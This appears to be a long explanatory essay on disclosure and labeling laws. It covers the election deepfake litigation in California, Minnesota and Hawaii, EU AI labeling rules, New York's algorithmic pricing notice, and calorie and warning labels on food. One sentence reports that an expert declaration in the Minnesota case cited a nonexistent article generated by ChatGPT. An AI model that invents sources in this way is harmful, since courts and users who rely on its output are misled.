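Christopher Kohls posts political parodies online under the name "Mr Reagan." On July 26, 2024, he released a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire." He labeled it "PARODY" in the title. Elon Musk shared the video on X the same day without saying it was a parody, and his post drew over 100 million views. California Governor Gavin Newsom replied that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal.

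On September 17 Newsom signed two laws on election deepfakes, meaning realistic media that show people saying or doing things they didn't. AB 2839 applied to people who distribute deepfakes, and AB 2655 to large platforms that host them. Kohls sued the same day.

AB 2839 was a ban with an exception for labeled content. It prohibited anyone from knowingly and maliciously distributing deceptive election media that was reasonably likely to harm a candidate's prospects or falsely undermine confidence in the result. It applied for 120 days before an election and, for some content, 60 days after it. Anyone who received the media could sue for damages. A parodist could avoid liability with the statement "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody," which had to stay on screen throughout, in type no smaller than the largest text in the video. In Kohls's video, a label that size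 would have filled the frame. According to *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, which represents Kohls, legislators had replaced an exemption for parody with the label requirement.

### Why the parody label failed

Judge John Mendez blocked almost all of AB 2839 within weeks. His *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024) explains that most parodies are "humorous artistic endeavors" and not commercial speech. California did not argue that Kohls's video was an advertisement, so Zauderer review did not apply. Mendez added that the label would also fail a more lenient test, because a notice that covers the screen is unduly burdensome.

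In its final ruling, *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California applied strict scrutiny to the whole law. California had asked for the somewhat easier-to-meet standard that courts use for campaign finance disclosures. Judge Mendez refused because satire is creative work and a mandatory disclaimer, which he wrote "would kill the joke," meant the state was interfering with the work itself.

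That line is slightly oversimplified, since Kohls had labeled his own video and it still found a huge audience. The argument better suits another plaintiff, the Babylon Bee, a satirical site whose deadpan news stories are sometimes mistaken for real ones. For Kohls, the main problem was the size of the required label.

Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in honest elections. He cited the robocalls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, in which a fake Joe Biden told people not to vote. But he found the state had milder options. It could have limited the law to falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or allowed lawsuits only by candidates who had suffered actual harm. It could also have relied on fact-checking, including X's Community Notes, in which users write corrections that appear under a post. The law also discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes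 that hurt a candidate but not ones that flattered a candidate.

Only AB 2839's label requirement for audio survived the first ruling. Recordings needed a spoken disclosure at the start, at the end and every two minutes in between, which Mendez had called reasonable on its face. In 2025 he struck down this requirement too, because it applied only to candidates who made fakes of themselves. His injunction protects only the named plaintiffs, so another satirist would have to bring a new case, though probably an easy one.

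### AB 2655 and Section 230

AB 2655, which would have required large platforms to block some deceptive election content, failed for a different reason. It conflicted with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects platforms from liability for most of what their users post, and federal law overrides conflicting state law. Mendez announced his decision from the bench on August 5, 2025, saying that no part of the statute could be saved "because the entire statute is preempted," as the Daily Journal's *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law* (2025) reported. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) rests on Section 230 alone.

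California appealed the Section 230 ruling. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that X defended the ruling before the Ninth Circuit in March 2026, while Kohls, the Babylon Bee and the video platform Rumble argued that the law also violates the First Amendment. They said California had not proved that such content "has ever deceived a single voter." The appeals court does not appear to have ruled yet. If it sides with California, a court will still have to resolve the First Amendment questions about AB 2655.

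### Minnesota and Hawaii

More than two dozen states have laws on election deepfakes, and many allow the content if it carries a label. The text of Minnesota's law has no such exception. It criminalizes sharing a deepfake within 90 days of an election without the depicted person's consent, if the sharer knows or should know that it is fake and intends to hurt a candidate or influence the result.

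Kohls also challenged Minnesota's law, but the Eighth Circuit found that he lacked standing because his videos were labeled as parody. The statute covers only media so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that videos with such labels "are not deep fakes under the statute," so the law did not threaten Kohls. His co-plaintiff, the state legislator Mary Franson, had standing because she had reshared Musk's unlabeled post. But the court denied her a preliminary injunction because she had waited 16 months to challenge a law she had voted for.

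The state submitted an expert's declaration that free speech could not counteract deepfakes, but the declaration cited a nonexistent article generated by ChatGPT. The trial judge excluded the declaration, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024).

X has sued Minnesota separately. A judge rejected its Section 230 claim, as MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports, and held in December 2025 that X had not shown that the law could harm it. After X amended its complaint, the state asked the judge in September 2026 to dismiss that version too, again for lack of standing, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. Minnesota's ban therefore remained enforceable as of December 2026, and no court seems to have decided whether it violates the First Amendment.

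Hawaii's Act 191 was closer to California's law. It banned the reckless distribution of deceptive election media without a disclaimer. In a video, the disclaimer had to appear throughout, in letters at least as large as any other text. Anyone who had altered existing footage also had to cite the original. Dawn O'Brien, one of the law's challengers, wanted to post an AI-generated picture of the governor holding a sign that read "Satire and parody require labels."

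A federal judge permanently barred Hawaii from enforcing the law on January 30, 2026, three days before it was due to apply again. The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treated the disclaimer as compelled political speech and applied strict scrutiny. Hawaii's lawyers had conceded that the law covered even a direct message to one person. They could not show that teaching voters to recognize deepfakes would work less well than a ban. The state's own expert agreed that such teaching would help and objected mainly to its cost.

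### A label rule that might survive

A state that wants to keep a label requirement should probably copy the sponsor-disclosure rules for political advertisements that the Supreme Court upheld in *Citizens United*. A law could require campaigns and political committees to put "Contains AI-generated audio" on paid advertisements, in ordinary legible type. It would have to treat flattering and hostile fakes alike, leave enforcement to an election agency, and exempt ordinary users and satirists.

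Even this rule would be at some risk in the western states. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit said that a pure transparency measure gets strict scrutiny if it compels noncommercial speech, and both the California and Hawaii judges relied on that statement. The state would have to convince a court that an AI label on a campaign advertisement is more like a sponsor's name than like the parody label in AB 2839. The state has a decent argument, because both the AI label and the sponsor's name disclose where a paid message came from, but the AI label also gives viewers a reason to doubt what they are watching.

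The Eighth Circuit's reading of Minnesota's law suggests another design, in which a label is a defense and the speaker chooses its wording. Kohls's label needed no official sentence or minimum type size. It only had to keep a reasonable person from being fooled. This design removes most of the compelled-speech problem, but the ban on unlabeled fakes would still have to survive a court challenge on its own, so it should be narrow. The best candidates are fakes that misstate the date of an election or the location of a polling place, since Mendez suggested such a limit.

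A state can defend a disclosure rule much more easily when the deepfake is used to sell something. A rule requiring fake celebrity endorsements to be labeled as fake regulates commercial speech and prevents deception, so it should get Zauderer review.

### Marking and labeling in the European Union

The EU's AI Act imposes labeling duties on both providers and deployers of AI systems. Article 50(2) requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect it as artificial. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems that only assist with standard editing are exempt. Article 50(4) covers deployers, the people and organizations that use AI systems other than for personal, non-professional purposes. They must disclose that deepfakes are artificial and that text published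 to inform the public on matters of public interest is AI-generated, though the text requirement doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

These duties began to apply in August 2026, although the proposed transitional relief would give providers of generators already on the market some extra months to comply with the marking duty. The European Commission also organized a voluntary code of practice. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would combine several techniques, such as metadata attached to the file and an invisible watermark in the content, because no single technique is reliable enough. Deployers would use a common icon.

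The EU places a much lighter disclosure burden on satire than California tried to impose. For an evidently artistic, satirical or fictional work, Article 50(4) requires only that the creator disclose the AI content in a way that does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work. Kohls earns money from his videos, so he would probably count as a deployer in the EU, but a small icon in the corner would likely satisfy the requirement. An American court might still object to the state making him display the icon, but European law has no equally strong presumption against compelled speech.

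Machine-readable marks can also help when a visible label is lost in reposting, as Kohls's was when Musk shared his video. A watermark can stay with the file, and a platform can use it to restore the label. This doesn't depend on the honesty of the person posting. But people can strip metadata and damage watermarks, and someone who intends to deceive voters can choose a downloadable model that adds neither, so the marks will mostly catch careless or honest users.

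### What labels do to belief and persuasion

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues tested whether a label makes an argument less convincing. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told a third group nothing about who wrote it. The messages moved people's views by 9.74 percentage points on average. About 95 percent of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people changed their minds, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they meant to share it.

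Four of the five steps from notice to action worked almost perfectly here, but the last did not follow, probably because it didn't matter much to readers who wrote the messages. Knowing the author doesn't change the quality of an argument that college athletes bring in money and deserve a share, so being persuaded by it is not necessarily a mistake. The result would be more troubling if the messages had been false.

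Labels reduce belief when the content serves as evidence for a factual claim. *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which a total of 7,579 Americans saw social media posts. Process labels said that AI had generated the content, while other labels warned that the content could mislead. All of the labels lowered belief in the posts' claims. Process labels, the kind most laws require, had little effect on how likely people said they were to engage with a post.

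A process label also lowers belief in true claims. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labeled as AI-generated as less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false. Many readers seem to have assumed that no human had checked the text. This is a problem for legislatures, because a mandatory label would also make a campaign's accurate claims less believable when the campaign illustrates them with AI.

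A deepfake video can influence people even when they know it is fake. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky (2026) ran three experiments in which roughly 670 participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some were warned beforehand that the video was fake. The warnings helped somewhat, but many participants who believed them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt. The samples were small, and the confessions concerned strangers, so the effect may be weaker for a famous politician about whom voters already have firm opinions. Psychologists have long found that people also keep relying on retracted news stories even when they remember the correction, especially if they have no alternative explanation.

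A viewer of a parody who knows that Harris never called herself a diversity hire can still enjoy the insult and think a little less of her. A label corrects the false belief that she said it, but it doesn't rebut the criticism, and a state shouldn't require it to. This is a problem for laws like AB 2839, which declared the harm to be damage to a candidate's electoral prospects, because there is little evidence that labels prevent that damage. There is much stronger evidence that labels serve the more modest purpose of telling voters which recordings are real.

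### What unlabeled content gains

When some content is labeled, people may assume that unlabeled content is genuine. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues (2020) called this the implied truth effect. In an experiment with more than 5,000 people, they put warnings on some false headlines but not others. Participants who saw these warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than did a control group that saw no warnings.

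Sandra Höltervennhoff and colleagues found a similar effect for AI labels in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images* (2025), a survey experiment with more than 1,300 participants in the United States and the EU. Labels made claims with AI-generated images less credible, whether the claims were true or false. When labels were in use, participants also found false claims with human-made images more believable. An old photograph with a misleading caption needs no AI label, so a propagandist who uses one can comply with a labeling law and benefit from it.

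Suppose a feed contains 100 political clips, of which 80 are authentic, 10 are AI parodies and 10 are AI fakes meant to deceive. If the parodists obey a law requiring labels and the deceivers ignore it, 90 clips have no label and 10 of those are deceptive. An unlabeled clip then has an 11 percent chance of being deceptive, up from 10 percent for any clip before the law. Even so, viewers who assume that every fake is labeled will trust those 90 clips more than they did before.

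## New York's notice that an algorithm set the price

The election labels in California and Hawaii failed largely because political parody, unlike a price tag, is not commercial speech. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, which the legislature passed in May 2025 as part of a budget bill, requires sellers to display this sentence in capitals beside certain prices: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA."

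The National Retail Federation's *Brief and Special Appendix for Plaintiff-Appellant* (2026) reprints the statute. A business must give notice when it sets the price of a specific product with an algorithm that uses a New York consumer's personal data and shows that consumer the price. The statute broadly defines an algorithm as any automated computation that follows rules, and personal data as anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device, including shopping cart contents and medical records. The requirement covers only dynamic prices, meaning those that fluctuate with conditions. The notice must appear at or near every display of the price, in lettering that an average consumer can easily see.

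The Act exempts insurers and many financial institutions. It also exempts discounts for the seller's existing subscribers, if the new price is below their contract price. Ride-hailing companies need not give notice when they use a passenger's location to calculate a fare from mileage and trip time.

Suppose the shoe shop sells a pair for $100 and sometimes charges other prices:

| Price a New York shopper sees | Notice required? |
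|---|---|
| $80, in a sale open to everyone | No, the shop used no personal data |
| $90, because the pair has sat in the shopper's online cart | Yes |
| $110, because software predicts from browsing history that the shopper will pay it | Yes |
| $85, for a subscriber whose contract price is $100 | No, exempt |
| $95, drawn at random in a price test | Probably not |

Only the state attorney general can enforce the Act. She must first send a letter that identifies the violation and gives the seller time to fix it. If the seller doesn't, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation, and the state doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed.

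### The retailers' argument that a true sentence can mislead

The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued on July 2, 2025, six days before the Act took effect. Its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) calls the notice a "misleading and ominous warning". The group does not deny that the notice is literally true wherever the law requires it, but argues that shoppers will wrongly conclude that the store has examined sensitive information, such as their health or income, and that it has raised their price. The group says its members mostly use data to offer discounts, and several small businesses swore that they had never used it to charge anyone more. The group also objects that the notice's passive voice suggests that machines rather than people set the price.

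The Zauderer case gives this argument some support, since the lawyer's promise about fees was also literally true but misleading. The National Retail Federation argues that shoppers will misunderstand "personal data" in much the same way. It notes that the Oxford English Dictionary now associates the phrase especially with confidential information, such as a person's finances and medical history. It also relies on a Ninth Circuit decision that rejected a cancer warning about the weedkiller glyphosate as misleading.

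### Judge Rakoff's ruling

Judge Jed Rakoff of the federal district court in Manhattan dismissed the suit on October 8, 2025. He ruled on the complaint alone, before either side could gather evidence, and refused to let the retailers revise it.

Nobody disputed that the notice was commercial speech. The retailers argued that the *Central Hudson* test applied because the exemptions favor some sellers over others. They relied on *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down limits on using doctors' prescribing records for drug marketing. Rakoff replied that *Sorrell* concerned a restriction on speech, whereas a disclosure requirement leaves sellers free to say whatever else they like.

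The judge found the sentence "plainly factual." A seller has to display it only when it is true, so it is necessarily accurate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"* reproduces his explanation of how the glyphosate case differed. The warning in that case used the word "known" in a legal sense that ordinary readers would not recognize. The retailers identified no such word in the pricing notice and instead attacked its overall message. He called their predictions about how customers would react "entirely speculative."

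In considering whether the disclosure was controversial, Rakoff distinguished the debate about a practice from the fact that a store engages in it. People may disagree about whether algorithmic pricing is fair, but a store does not take a side by disclosing that it uses the practice, and it may add that its algorithm saves customers money. He noted that the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind him, had recently applied Zauderer review to a law requiring employers' staff handbooks to describe workplace rights related to abortion.

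Finally, he held that the notice was reasonably related to the state's interest in informing consumers about the terms of a sale. He rejected the view that Zauderer review covers only deception, and he required no studies. In his view, the harm was not hypothetical, because the retailers admitted that they charged different people different prices and shoppers would not otherwise learn this. He found that the Vermont milk case did not support the retailers' argument, because personal data does change the price, and that one sentence on a web page was not an undue burden.

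Most of Rakoff's reasoning follows Second Circuit precedent closely. It is weakest on how shoppers would react to the notice. He faulted the retailers for speculating, but he ended the case before they could commission a survey.

### The appeal

The retailers appealed, and business groups asked the Second Circuit to go further than the retailers had. *Brief of Amicus Curiae Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026) argues that strict scrutiny applies because the notice expresses a viewpoint. A sponsor of an earlier bill had written that algorithmic pricing is "deceptive and unfair", and the Chamber sees the notice as a way to make stores repeat that opinion. The Chamber also argues that Zauderer review covers the terms of a sale, such as the price, but not the internal decisions behind them. It warns that the definitions are broad enough to cover student and senior discounts. The Washington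 Legal Foundation's *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) summarizes the group's brief, which contends that Rakoff used the wrong standard and that New York had shown no harm to the public.

The viewpoint argument has little chance in this court. The retailers concede that the Second Circuit has never applied strict scrutiny to a required commercial disclosure, and they raise the argument mainly to preserve it for the Supreme Court. The Chamber's distinction between a price and the way a store sets it is a stronger argument. But a shopper who pays $110 for shoes that the next customer gets for $90 would probably regard the use of personal data as part of the transaction.

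The New York Attorney General's *Brief for Appellee* (2026) defends the notice as a plain statement of fact. The state doubts that anyone would think a store had used their Social Security number to price grilling tools. Stores that use only harmless data can say so. The state also argues that the Act would pass the Central Hudson test, citing studies of price differences and the Supreme Court's willingness to accept "simple common sense" as evidence.

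The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026), a research and advocacy group, adds that the required sentence contains no loaded language such as "We surveilled you to raise your prices". EPIC also warns that if this notice triggers a stricter test, the same reasoning would endanger long-standing laws that make companies disclose how they use personal data. To show that people lack this information, it cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 67 percent of Americans said they understood little or nothing about what companies do with their data.

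The retailers' best chance is probably their procedural argument. They say that how shoppers read the notice is a question of fact, and that they should at least be allowed to revise their complaint and present a survey. The state replies that they never asked Rakoff for permission to revise it, that no such survey exists, and that isolated confusion would not matter. The judges could accept the retailers' argument and revive the case without finding anything wrong with the Act.

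The Second Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of December 2026. New York can still enforce the Act in the meantime, because it had promised to wait only until 30 days after Rakoff's ruling and the retailers did not appeal his refusal to grant a preliminary injunction.

### Customer data and rent recommendations

Law360's *NYC's Food Apps Data Law Goes Too Far, 2nd Circ. Says* reports that in 2026 the Second Circuit ruled that New York City violated the First Amendment by requiring DoorDash, Grubhub and other delivery apps to share customers' data with the restaurants that prepare their orders, even though the data would have been accurate. Zauderer review concerns what a seller tells customers about its own goods and terms, but this law made the apps disclose facts about their customers to other businesses. In 2014, the same court applied intermediate scrutiny to a rule that made a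 company mention a competitor. The pricing notice is safer than either of those requirements because a store describes only its own price, to the person who may pay it.

*RealPage v. James*, the challenge to New York's law against rent-setting algorithms, concerned a restriction rather than a required notice. A federal district judge in New York treated the software's recommendations as commercial speech. On that view, a state that restricts them must meet the Central Hudson test and cannot avoid it by calling them conduct. In *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*, Devlin (2026) sees the First Amendment becoming an issue for personalized pricing laws in general.

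A ban on personalized retail prices might still be easier to defend than a ban on rent recommendations. RealPage's software advises landlords, but a store that charges $110 is not advising anyone. In *Expressions Hair Design v. Schneiderman* (2017), the Supreme Court said that ordinary price regulation affects speech only incidentally. New York could therefore probably forbid some personalized prices without much First Amendment risk. This strengthens Ben-Shahar and Schneider's complaint that legislatures choose notices when a stronger rule is available.

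### What a shopper learns from the notice

A shopper who reads the notice learns that the store used some personal data, but not which data or whether her price went up or down. The New York Attorney General told the Second Circuit that because the sentence reveals neither the type of data nor how the algorithm calculated the price, it cannot imply anything sinister about either. The Chamber of Commerce cited the same omissions to argue that the notice does not remedy any harm, because customers still will not know why they are paying a particular price. The vague wording makes the notice easier to defend as purely factual, but if the Central Hudson test applied, it would be harder to show that the notice directly advances the state's aim.

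Suppose the shoe shop personalizes 1,000 prices, lowering 900 and raising 100. All 1,000 shoppers see the same notice. Those who assume the shop is overcharging them are wrong nine times out of ten, and some may turn down a discount.

The notice could still be useful if it prompts shoppers to compare prices or disable tracking cookies, as the state suggests. Neither step requires knowing which data the store used. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the purchase. EPIC cites a report that Target's app charged $100 more for a television when the customer was near a Target store, a difference that would justify a few minutes of checking. The state's example is a carton of eggs that Instacart, a grocery delivery company, sold at five prices between $3.99 and $4.79. Few people will investigate an 80-cent difference, although such differences add up over a year of groceries.

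The retailers propose limiting the notice to cases in which a store uses certain kinds of data to raise a price. The state uses the eggs to show why this is difficult. They had five prices and none was official, so it isn't clear who is paying extra. A legislature could avoid this problem by requiring stores to display the lowest price they had offered for the same item that day. Shoppers would learn much more, and the disclosure would still be a fact about the store's own prices. But it would also burden stores more, and they would fight it harder.

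### Evidence from experiments and from stores

There is little evidence about how people react to notices of personalized pricing. The OECD's *The Effects of Online Disclosure about Personalised Pricing on Consumers* (2021), the most relevant work, reports laboratory experiments in Ireland and Chile. The disclosures did little to help participants recognize personalized pricing and had no significant effect on what they bought. New York's sentence is blunter than many online disclosures, so more people may notice it, but no published experiment appears to have tested its exact wording. We don't yet know whether the notice will drive customers away, as retailers fear, or whether it will lead them to compare prices, as the state hopes.

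The European Union has had a similar rule since May 2022. Online sellers must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalize a price, but EU law does not prescribe the notice's wording or require sellers to state in it whether the price rose or fell.

Evidence on compliance in New York is mostly anecdotal. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Uber had begun showing the notice to customers there, though the company insisted that its fares depended on geography and demand. If many companies display the notice whenever they are in doubt, shoppers will see it so often that it no longer helps them tell one store from another. Other sellers may not display it at all, since the attorney general must send a letter and allow time for a fix before seeking a penalty.

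The clearest change in pricing so far came from an investigation that the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative and the magazine Consumer Reports published in December 2025. Shoppers compared Instacart prices for the same items, from the same store, at the same time. Prices differed on nearly 74 percent of the items, by up to 23 percent. Instacart ended its price tests later that month. It had said that it assigned the prices at random and did not use personal data. If so, the Act would not have required a notice on any of them.

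## Calorie counts and other food labels

New York's pricing notice is too new for anyone to have measured its effect. The evidence on food labels is much better, because governments have required them for decades and researchers have tested them in restaurants, supermarkets and laboratories. Lawsuits over food labels have also produced several of the main precedents on required disclosures, including one from the Second Circuit, which will decide the retailers' appeal.

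### New York City's calorie counts

In December 2006 New York City's Board of Health ordered restaurants that voluntarily published calorie counts to put them on their menus. Many restaurants stopped publishing the counts instead, and a federal judge struck the rule down because it conflicted with federal law on voluntary nutrition claims. In January 2008 the city replaced it with a rule for every chain with at least 15 outlets nationwide, which covered about a tenth of the city's restaurants. The chains had to print the calories next to each item, as prominently as its name or price.

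The restaurants' trade association sued. According to the Second Circuit's decision in *New York State Restaurant Ass'n v. New York City Board of Health* (2009), the chains offered to put the numbers on posters, brochures, counter mats and food wrappers instead. The city refused because customers rarely saw these. In one study, only 3.1 percent of customers had noticed the calorie information that restaurants already provided. Noticing a disclosure is the first of the five steps toward acting on it. The city chose the menu because customers have to look at it anyway.

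The restaurant chains challenging New York City's calorie rule did not dispute that calorie counts are factual, but they objected that the rule put calories ahead of other nutrients. The Second Circuit applied Zauderer review, which it had extended beyond rules meant to prevent deception in an earlier case about mercury in consumer products. It held that a city may require one fact without requiring every related fact. The restaurants also cited the decision against Vermont's milk labels, but the court distinguished that case because New York wanted to reduce obesity, not just satisfy consumers' curiosity.

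The city had good evidence that diners were misinformed. One study found that restaurant dishes contained almost twice as many calories as people expected. At Chili's, a smoked turkey sandwich had 930 calories and a sirloin steak had 540. The city had much less evidence that posting calorie counts would help people lose weight. In the ABA Journal's *The National Pulse*, the restaurants' lawyer, Kent Yalowitz, called the policy "untethered to any science whatsoever". This argument didn't help him in court, because the restaurants had conceded that they would lose if Zauderer review applied.

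The ruling came nine years before NIFLA, but the calorie rule would probably still survive in court. A calorie count describes the restaurant's own product, takes up little space and corrects a documented mistake. Congress adopted a similar rule in 2010 for chains with 20 or more outlets, and it took effect nationwide in 2018.

### The size of San Francisco's soda warning

In 2015 San Francisco ordered sellers to put a warning on billboards, posters and similar advertisements for sugary drinks. It read "Drinking beverages with added sugar(s) contributes to obesity, diabetes, and tooth decay" and named the city as its source. The warning had to appear inside a rectangular border and fill at least 20 percent of the advertisement. The city exempted television, newspapers and drink containers.

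In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), all eleven Ninth Circuit judges voted to block the ordinance, but they gave four different explanations. The majority opinion applies Zauderer review to health warnings and addresses the question of burden without deciding whether the warning was true. The city's expert had cited a study of a nearly identical warning that covered 10 percent of the image, and concluded that such a warning improved people's understanding of the harms and might reduce purchases. The majority reasoned that a warning half the size of the one the city required would therefore achieve the city's goals.

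San Francisco pointed out that some warnings for tobacco and prescription drugs also take up 20 percent of a label or advertisement. The judges answered that this common practice did not show that the warning left enough room for the advertiser's own message. They neither approved a 10 percent warning nor ruled out a larger one supported by better evidence. The city's expert said that larger warnings work better, but nothing in the record showed how much better. A government that wants a large notice should therefore test it against a smaller one before passing the law.

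Judge Christen, joined by Chief Judge Thomas, would have blocked the warning because it was inaccurate. The word "diabetes" covers type 1 diabetes, which sugary drinks are not known to cause, and a type 1 diabetic may need a soda to treat low blood sugar. Judge Ikuta thought that NIFLA protected only warnings with a long history, and noted that federal regulators generally consider added sugar safe. Judge Nguyen would have limited Zauderer review to misleading advertising.

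Christen's objection was the easiest to fix. The city rewrote the warning to mention weight gain and type 2 diabetes, and reduced its minimum size to 10 percent, according to CSPI's *San Francisco sugary drink warning*. The beverage industry replied that the new version still ignored serious First Amendment problems. In July 2021 the city approved a settlement under which the industry would drop its suit if the city repealed the warning, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Joint Stipulation* (2021). No appeals court appears to have ruled on the smaller version.

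### Texas's warning about additives

Texas passed a broader food warning law in 2025. Senate Bill 25 lists 44 ingredients, including several artificial colors, bleached flour and the preservatives BHA and BHT. With some exceptions, a product containing any of them must carry a warning that it has an ingredient "not recommended for human consumption" by the authorities in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The requirement applies to labels developed or copyrighted on or after January 1, 2027. Fines can reach $50,000 a day for each product, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Food Industry Groups Challenge Texas Law Requiring Warning Labels*.

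The warning is much vaguer than a calorie count. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) points out that it doesn't identify the ingredient, the country or the reason for concern. "Not recommended" could mean anything from a ban to the absence of an endorsement. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also opposes the law, reports that Texas accepts the weaker reading. But a Texas Senate analysis described the listed ingredients as banned in all four places, which the Chamber says is true of very few.

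Judge Alan Albright blocked the law on February 11, 2026, in a suit by four food and beverage trade associations. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) finds that strict scrutiny probably applies because the state dictated what the companies had to say. Albright rejected Zauderer review because he found the warning controversial, though he barely explained that finding and did not decide whether the warning was misleading. He added that the law would fail even the Central Hudson test because Texas, despite its substantial interest in its residents' health, could have run its own advertising campaign and had not shown that one would be ineffective.

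Texas also argued that food companies, which sell products such as Froot Loops and ketchup with different ingredients abroad, would start selling those versions in Texas to avoid the warning. The industry called this an "impermissibly roundabout way" to improve health. Albright did not discuss the argument separately, although it is probably the best answer to his suggestion of an advertising campaign. A public campaign about food dyes gives a cereal company some reason to change its recipe, but a warning on its own box gives it a much stronger one. The state would still need to show that the new recipe is healthier, because replacing a harmless dye would not improve health.

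Texas appealed on March 5, 2026. The Fifth Circuit does not appear to have ruled as of December 2026, so the injunction still protects the trade associations' members. Even if Texas wins, the warning may appear on few products. McGuireWoods' *Product Liability and Mass Tort Monitor* (2026) reports that the state health department has exempted ingredients that are generally recognized as safe or that federal regulators have found safe. Most of the 44 ingredients fall into those categories.

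### Eleven calories per meal

The best summary of the research on calorie labels is a 2025 review by Natasha Clarke and colleagues for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of health evidence. They found 25 studies, most of them in real restaurants, cafeterias or supermarkets. Pooling the randomized experiments, they estimated that labels reduce the calories people select by 1.8 percent, or 11 calories in a 600-calorie meal, and they rated this evidence as highly certain. Labels may reduce the calories people eat by more, 5.9 percent or 35 calories, but the evidence for that figure is weaker.

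Suppose someone eats three 600-calorie restaurant meals a week:

| | Calories selected | Calories eaten (less certain) |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction per meal | 11 | 35 |
| Reduction per week | 33 | 105 |
| Share of a weekly diet of 14,000 calories | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Over a year, 33 calories a week adds up to about 1,700. By the old rule that a pound of body fat equals 3,500 calories, this person would lose about half a pound, though the rule exaggerates long-term weight loss. For someone who always picks the 930-calorie turkey sandwich, 1.8 percent is 17 calories per meal. The effects are small, but the labels are cheap and reach millions of people.

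England has required calorie labels since April 2022 at restaurants, cafes and takeaways run by businesses with at least 250 employees. Megan Polden and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 6,500 customers at 330 outlets before and after the law took effect and found no significant change in the calories people bought or ate. The study had no comparison group, and its margin of error was wide enough to include the 11-calorie reduction expected from the Cochrane review. England's labels may therefore work about as well as labels elsewhere, but they didn't have a large effect.

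The survey helps explain why. The share of customers who noticed calorie information rose from about 17 percent to 32 percent, so two-thirds still missed it. Only about a fifth of those who noticed it, or roughly 7 percent of all customers, said they used it. For the average to fall by 11 calories, those customers would have to cut about 160 calories each, slightly more than a can of cola contains.

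New York's calorie labels had a somewhat larger effect at Starbucks. Bryan Bollinger, Phillip Leslie and Alan Sorensen (2011) studied the chain's transactions and found that calories per purchase fell by 6 percent after the city's rule began. Almost all of the reduction came from food. Customers kept buying the same drinks, perhaps because most had come for a particular drink and only sometimes added food.

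### Chile's black octagons

Since June 2016, Chile has required a black octagon, shaped like a stop sign, on the front of packaged foods that exceed government limits. Each octagon states that the product is high in calories, sugar, saturated fat or sodium, so shoppers don't have to know how much sugar, for example, is too much.

Lindsey Smith Taillie and colleagues (2021) followed the packaged food and drink purchases of 2,381 Chilean households. They compared purchases after the law took effect with a forecast based on earlier trends:

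| Nutrient purchased | Change from forecast | Amount per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| Calories | −3.5% | 16.4 calories |
| Sugar | −10.2% | 11.5 calories' worth |
| Saturated fat | −3.9% | 2.2 calories' worth |
| Sodium | −4.7% | 27.7 milligrams |

The octagonal labels can't be credited with the entire 10 percent drop in sugar purchases. The same law restricted advertising to children and prohibited schools from selling the labeled products, and Chile had changed its tax on sugary drinks shortly before. There was also no comparable population without the law. Still, the drop is large for a policy that left adults free to buy whatever they wanted.

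Nano Barahona, Cristóbal Otero and Sebastián Otero (2023) found that shoppers switched from labeled to unlabeled products mainly when they had wrongly thought the labeled ones were healthy. An octagonal warning label therefore reduces sales of a wholesome-looking breakfast cereal more than sales of a chocolate bar, which shoppers already knew was high in sugar.

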